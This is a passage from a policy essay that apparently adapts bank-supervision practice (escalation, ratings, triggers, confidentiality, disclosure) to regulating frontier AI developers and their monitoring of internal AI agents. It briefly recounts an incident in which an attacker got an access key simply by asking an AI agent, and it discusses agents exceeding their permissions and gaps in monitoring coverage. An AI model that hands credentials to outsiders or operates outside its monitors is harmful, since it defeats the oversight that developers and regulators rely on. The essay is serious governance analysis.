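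Supervisors also rotate their teams, and ARI would require this for AI examiners. Rotation helps only if new examiners can contradict their predecessors, which the new supervisory team at Silicon Valley Bank struggled to do.

Banning AI examiners from working for any leading developer would rule out most of the best jobs in the field and scare off recruits. Narrower rules would deter fewer people. They could require examiners to sell any shares in AI developers, avoid examining a former employer, and take several months of paid leave before joining a company they had examined. Comparing examinations across companies would also help, since an unusually lenient team would stand out.

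Companies can also influence a regulator before it exists. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### Files worth stealing

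In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) learned that intruders had used an administrator's account to read its staff's email. It told Congress in April that the messages included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been able to read about 150,000 messages in roughly 100 accounts since mid-2023. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then restricted the information they sent to the OCC electronically, even though they were legally bound to cooperate with it. After a similar breach, AI developers that supply information voluntarily could stop supplying it altogether.

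METR holds confidential material from several developers and has also been attacked. As METR (2026) recounts, one of its researchers ran AI agents in March on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's AI-written software silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key that gave it access to a model, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was so used to running large tests that it did not notice the usage at first. The damage was limited because the researcher had no access to sensitive data and the key worked only for public models.

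The other incident came closer to confidential material. In May, hackers who seemed to want access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, METR mistakenly exposed a way to query one of its databases, which was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models but also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had touched the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

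METR sorts its data into four levels and puts barriers around the two most sensitive. The barriers worked in March, but in May they gave less protection than they appeared to because someone had put sensitive data outside them. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. A regulator should do both before it receives its first filing.

Regulators can best protect sensitive information by holding less of it. Officials do not need a copy of a model's weights to count how often its agents exceeded their permissions, and they can test an unreleased model on the developer's own computers. They could read the most sensitive documents at the company and take away only notes, much as METR's staff at Anthropic work on company equipment. However, the company can then see what they open, and a regulator needs evidence it can produce if it later has to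 defend a penalty in court. To preserve that evidence, the regulator could require the company to seal a copy of each document an examiner relied on and keep it for several years.

The regulator will have to hold some files itself. The most useful one, a comparison of every developer's best internal model and the gaps in its monitoring, would also show a thief which company to target and how. Staff could keep it on computers with no internet connection, using code names for the companies and storing the key elsewhere, but with only six developers, an expert might still guess the names. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's top espionage targets, and that some of its findings would themselves be national security secrets. Such findings might resemble the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that preceded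 the National Security Agency's call this week for urgent upgrades to cryptography. A regulator needs a way to pass findings like these to cleared officials without classifying everything else it learns.

Companies also worry that information they share with a regulator could be used against them in lawsuits. In the United States, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider may lose the right to keep it out of court. Congress has made an exception for banks, which can give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing that protection against anyone else. Courts also usually let bank supervisors keep their own opinions out of lawsuits, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts reports of bank examinations from public requests. AI developers would get none of these protections automatically, though the act's exemption for trade secrets would cover some of their filings,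 so an AI law should include all three.

Secrecy can also hide a regulator's own mistakes. Even after the financial crisis, the GAO could not name the banks whose weaknesses examiners had noticed before 2008. An AI law could give an inspector general and selected members of Congress full access to the regulator's files from the start, and open the files to researchers after a set number of years, once the models they describe are obsolete.

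### Developers in other countries

A bank with branches in several countries has a home supervisor, which oversees the whole group, and host supervisors, which oversee its local business. The Basel Committee settled this division in 1975, a year after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. The supervisors of a large international bank now meet in a group called a college, where the home supervisor shares its assessment and the hosts add what they have seen locally. Agreements between supervisors usually require the one receiving information to keep it confidential, use it only for supervision and ask before passing it on.

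Supervisory colleges don't help much if nobody oversees the whole group. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its holding company in Luxembourg, a main subsidiary in the Cayman Islands and its headquarters in London. Its supervisors formed a college in the late 1980s, but the bank's widespread fraud continued until regulators closed it in July 1991. The Basel Committee responded with minimum standards that let a host country restrict a foreign bank whose home supervisor did not oversee the entire group.

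Most leading AI developers are American, but the European Commission can demand documents from them and no US federal agency has a comparable routine power. The EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately, so American officials might learn about an American company from the Commission. The company would probably object, and the Commission would want information in return.

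Sharing methods would be an easier start. OpenAI suggests that the network of national AI safety institutes develop common ways to measure progress, which could later help governments check whether others were keeping to agreed safeguards. Institutes could run the same tests on the same released models and compare their scores to see whether British and American results meant the same thing. Once that worked, they could share findings about unreleased models. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo are unlikely to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards, which is another reason to give the job to a government.

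A regulator can learn less about a developer it cannot compel to share information, such as most of the Chinese ones. It can still test released models, read the company's technical papers, and ask cloud companies in its own country whether they rent computers to the developer. Test results show only the minimum the company could do on the day of release. Access to the EU market gives some leverage, because the EU's duties apply to any company that places a model there, wherever it is based. A company that wants European customers may answer questions, but one that only posts its weights online has less to lose by ignoring them.

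## What should follow from a finding?

A regulator with the right powers and staff may find that a developer's monitors check only half of what its AI agents do. It must then decide how hard to press the company to fix the problem. Bank supervisors have a series of increasingly harsh steps for this, and they call moving from one to the next "escalation".

### The steps at a bank

The mildest step is private advice. A new rule described in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) lets examiners offer "supervisory observations", which a bank need not act on or show to its board. The next step is a formal finding, usually called a matter requiring attention, which tells the bank to correct a weakness.

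An overall rating of 3 or worse on the five-point scale usually leads to an enforcement action. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) describes two kinds. In an informal action, such as a memorandum of understanding, the bank promises to make specific changes. Formal actions, which regulators generally publish, include written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines. According to GAO's second *Bank Supervision* report that year, the Federal Reserve generally responds to a rating of 3 with an informal action, while the OCC's policy makes a formal one likely.

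A low rating has other consequences. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, lists higher deposit insurance premiums and a duty to get approval before changing directors or senior managers. Regulators can also refuse to approve a merger, and Tarullo observes that banks may fix problems more diligently while they wait for that approval, because a delay is costly. A company about to release an AI model would feel similar pressure if it needed a regulator's approval, but a company that kept its best model for internal use would not.

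Bank supervisors did not always have these middle steps. Under the National Banking Act of 1863, the OCC could close a bank that broke the law. But closing it would also deprive local businesses of credit, so the OCC sometimes let violations pass. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and fines in 1978. An AI regulator whose only power was to block a model would face the OCC's old problem, since few officials would stop a release over a gap in monitoring.

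### Why supervisors stall

In 2018, the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, told Signature Bank in New York to improve its stress tests for cash shortages and its plan for emergency funding. GAO found that those recommendations were still open when the bank failed in March 2023. The FDIC took its first enforcement action against Signature the day before it failed. The Federal Reserve began an informal action against Silicon Valley Bank eight months before that bank failed but never finished it.

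Tarullo traces such delays partly to politics. In good times, hardly anyone outside the agencies wants banks to lend less. When regulators proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after large losses on such loans. Banks can also complain to senior officials or Congress about any demand they consider excessive, but outsiders rarely learn that an examiner was too lenient.

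Examiners have their own reasons to hesitate. If senior officials reject an examiner's proposal, the bank may hear about it and take that examiner less seriously afterwards. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this, and they generally told him that a bank's failure seemed distant and unlikely, while the consequences of departing from their leaders' priorities were immediate. He admits the survey was unscientific, but it fits the slow escalation at both failed banks.

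Even leaders who want strict supervision can make this worse. Each new priority goes on a list, and examiners protect themselves by working through it. They may issue findings on minor matters to show they have covered an item, leaving no time for dangers nobody listed. An AI regulator with two planned themes a year could fall into the same habit unless it reserved staff time for problems examiners chose themselves.

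Senior officials can also raise the standard of proof. The OCC and FDIC did so openly in a joint rule that took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Some courts had used a 1966 definition that treated an imprudent practice as unsafe if its possible consequences included abnormal risk or loss. Under OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must be likely to materially harm the bank's finances or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, or must already have caused such harm. For a formal finding, examiners need only show that such harm "could reasonably be expected" or that the bank broke a banking law.

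Opponents told the agencies that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, and cited the 2023 bank failures as a reason to concentrate on financial risks. Silicon Valley Bank's long list of findings on computer systems lends some support to that reply.

The standard would suit AI badly, though, because there is no record of past catastrophes to show that a particular gap in monitoring makes one likely. An AI law should let officials issue a formal finding when serious harm is possible, but require stronger evidence before they order a company to stop work. It should copy the bank rule's requirement that examiners explain the basis for each finding to the bank.

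### The same steps for an AI developer

| Step | At a bank | At an AI developer | Legal basis in the United States today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | Observations that the bank may ignore | A note on gaps in monitoring and permissions | None needed if the company cooperates |
| Formal finding | A matter requiring attention | An instruction to monitor every internal agent within 30 days | None in federal law or in California's and New York's acts |
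| Lower rating | A score from 1 to 5, with effects on insurance costs and mergers | A private grade for safeguards, which sets how often officials visit | None |
| Restriction | A limit on growth, such as the Federal Reserve's 2018 cap on Wells Fargo's assets | A ban on unsupervised work by a new internal model until a fix passes a test | No AI statute, although the administration has stopped some releases |
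| Public order | A cease-and-desist order or a fine | A published order to stop an activity, with a daily fine | Only state lawsuits, for example when a company breaks its own published framework |

The United States therefore has mild and severe responses to a finding, but almost nothing in between. CAISI can advise a company after testing its model, and the White House can press a company to hold a model back. Neither has a routine way to make a developer repair its monitoring by a set date.

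The European Commission has more intermediate options because it can restrict models and fine providers, but these powers may not cover agents that a company uses only internally.

A rating would be the hardest step to copy from bank supervision. Bank ratings matter because other laws attach consequences to them, and no law does so for AI. Congress could start with a simple consequence, such as barring federal agencies from buying new services from a developer with the lowest rating.

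### Deciding the response in advance

Regulators can commit in advance to specific responses to particular results. US banking law already does this. Under prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks into five categories by how much capital they hold and must take stronger action as a bank drops to lower categories.

A rule with a fixed trigger makes it harder for officials to give in to a company or a politician at the last moment. Companies also know what to expect, and outsiders can see when officials have failed to act. Tarullo compares the independence and powers that Congress gave bank regulators to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, and a fixed trigger adds a further constraint.

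A trigger may measure the wrong thing. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent had common equity of 12% of its risk-weighted assets, above the average for its size, and Signature had 10%. Both banks failed within three months without setting off the capital triggers in time to help.

GAO concludes that regulators need more triggers, based on signs such as interest-rate risk, concentrated lending or investment, and poor management. It suggested this in 2011, but the regulators decided not to ask Congress for the change. A separate law required the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention at large banks. The Fed proposed them in 2012 but never finished them. Agencies are evidently slow to limit their own discretion, which is a reason for Congress to put the main triggers in law.

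Federal Reserve officials defended examiners' discretion to GAO, saying that specific criteria would leave examiners little room to respond to new kinds of risk. FDIC officials similarly said that the signs that mattered in the last crisis might not matter in the next. This objection is stronger for AI than for banking, because models change faster and nobody has seen the crisis that the triggers are supposed to prevent.

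The Federal Reserve has recently moved further towards discretion. Orrick's *Fed finalizes changes to the supervisory rating framework* (2025) explains that it grades large banking groups on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, using four grades from "broadly meets expectations" to "deficient-2". The Federal Reserve's *Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* removed a presumption that a group with a "deficient-1" grade would face enforcement action. A group with deficient governance can now count as well managed if its capital and liquidity are sound. Governor Michael Barr dissented in a Federal Reserve statement (2025), arguing that the change would "weaken large bank oversight". Tarullo calls the result paradoxical, and the change removes a warning that could come before any loss.

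An AI regulator could use triggers to set the minimum it must do and keep its discretion to do more. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Result | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Monitors check less than 90% of agents' actions in a month | Formal finding, with 30 days to correct it |
| A finding is still open after its deadline | No unsupervised work by new internal models in the affected teams until officials have tested the fix |
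| A model passes the developer's own danger threshold on the common test, and the promised safeguards are missing | No release or wider internal use until the safeguards work |
| A company misses a filing or refuses access | Daily fine |

The first three triggers concern missing safeguards rather than reported incidents, because companies would have a reason to search less if reporting an incident automatically brought a penalty. A developer could still stop at 91% monitoring coverage, so officials would need to be free to issue a finding even when a developer is above the threshold, for instance if the unmonitored 9% included the agents with the widest permissions.

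Officials who wanted to do less than the minimum would have to explain why in writing, and a named person would have to sign the explanation. The FDIC took a step in this direction in August 2023, when it began requiring examiners to consider escalating any serious matter that a bank has not corrected by the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing a decision not to. But a bank's cycle usually lasts a year, and AI capabilities could grow more than tenfold in that time at the faster pace estimated earlier.

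A written record would also expose disagreements between examiners and senior officials. Examiners of two banks told GAO that FDIC managers had changed conclusions without consulting them or had been unreceptive to other views. The OCC's procedures, by contrast, require staff to document such differences. Tarullo would go further and have an AI system search supervisory data for problems, since career concerns would not influence it, and record which officials dismissed each warning. An AI regulator that tried this would need to avoid using a model made by a company it was examining.

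### Should the public see the results?

Bank supervisors normally keep their conclusions secret. They made an exception for the 2009 stress test, and the published results probably helped to calm investors. According to GAO, some observers warned that publishing such results without a government promise of capital could start runs on weak banks.

Economists have debated whether regulators should disclose bank stress test results. Goldstein and Sapra (2012), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, start from the argument for market discipline. If investors can see that a bank is weak, they will charge it more to borrow, which gives the bank a reason to become safer. The published version also sets out several drawbacks. Banks may make poor decisions to look good on the test, and investors may overreact to bad news. Traders may also do less research of their own, which leaves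 supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

Goldstein and Sapra still favour disclosure on balance, because they think it makes the whole system more stable. According to Chicago Booth's summary of their advice, they would keep the test's models secret so that banks could not prepare for it, and publish each bank's detailed exposures so that investors could spot one that had cheated. Their paper reviews theory and does not measure these effects. The Federal Reserve has since published its models, which gives banks more chance to prepare for the test.

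In *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti took a firmer line in June 2020, when the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a pandemic-based stress test. They argued that disclosure was the main purpose of a stress test and that hiding the results would make the tests less credible. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* distinguishes stress tests from routine annual examinations, where publication could make it harder for supervisors to collect information. The distinction is useful because a stress test relies heavily on data that banks must file in a set form, while an examiner also depends on what staff are willing to say.

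AI developers have no depositors, so publishing reviews of them would carry little risk of a bank run. But market discipline would probably also be weaker than it is for banks. A public score showing that one company's model was the best at hacking might attract customers. The loss of candour would matter more than at banks, because officials have few outside records to check what a developer's staff tell them about its agents.

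A regulator should therefore publish its test results for released models, which outsiders can test anyway, and the general findings of each thematic review. It should name a company with weak safeguards only after the company has missed its deadline for fixing them, unless the public needs an earlier warning. The company would then have time to fix the problems privately and a good reason to do so. Tarullo points out that publishing findings cannot reveal what supervisors failed to see, and that it may push supervisors towards informal conversations that leave no record. Examiners might also allow generous deadlines to spare a company embarrassment, which is another reason to set deadlines beforehand.

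### When an average gives a company away

Removing names does not protect a company in a group of five or six. If a regulator publishes only that six developers monitor a mean of 82% of their agents' actions, and four of them have already published their own figures, anyone can calculate the mean for the other two.

| Developer | Share monitored | Who knows the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | Everyone |
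| B | 90% | Everyone |
| C | 88% | Everyone |
| D | 85% | Everyone |
| E | 40% | E and the regulator |
| F | 95% | F and the regulator |

A mean of 82% across six companies implies a total of 492. F can subtract the four public figures, which add up to 357, and its own 95 to learn that E monitors only 40% of its agents' actions. Anyone who stole F's figure could do the same. Other readers can work out only that E's and F's figures add up to 135, so each must be at least 35%.

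Rounding hardly helps. If the published 82% could be anything from 81.5% to 82.5%, F still knows that E's figure is between 37% and 43%. Publishing the mean as a range of 75% to 85% is better, but F can still tell that E's figure is 58% or lower.

The median reveals much less. Here it is 89%, halfway between B's and C's figures, and F could conclude only that E's figure is no higher than 88%. But an 89% median would also reassure the public while one company left most of its agents' actions unchecked. The regulator could add that at least one developer had a serious weakness, without giving its figure, though F would probably guess which one.

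Repeated reports can also reveal a company's figure. If a seventh developer joined the next quarter, the other six figures stayed the same and the mean fell to 80%, anyone could subtract the old total of 492 from the new total of 560 and find that the newcomer monitored 68%. A regulator has to check each release against its earlier ones and withhold any figure that would expose a company. California's anonymised incident reports will need the same check.

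Private letters that compare each company with its peers, as the Federal Reserve's horizontal reviews do, should say only whether the company is above or below the median on each question. With six developers, each company could learn a lot about its rivals even from a list of unnamed scores.

Delaying publication offers more protection. If the regulator waits until E has fixed its monitoring, the old figure is of little use to a thief. Capability figures also become less sensitive over time, since a model's capabilities could grow about threefold in six months at the faster pace. But the public then learns about a danger only after it has passed or a worse one has replaced it.

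Cleared officials and selected members of Congress should receive a full version of the finding, with names, as soon as it is ready. METR's redacted study of Anthropic had no such version for governments. Without a full version, a delay meant to protect E from thieves would also hide the problem from the people who could make E fix it.
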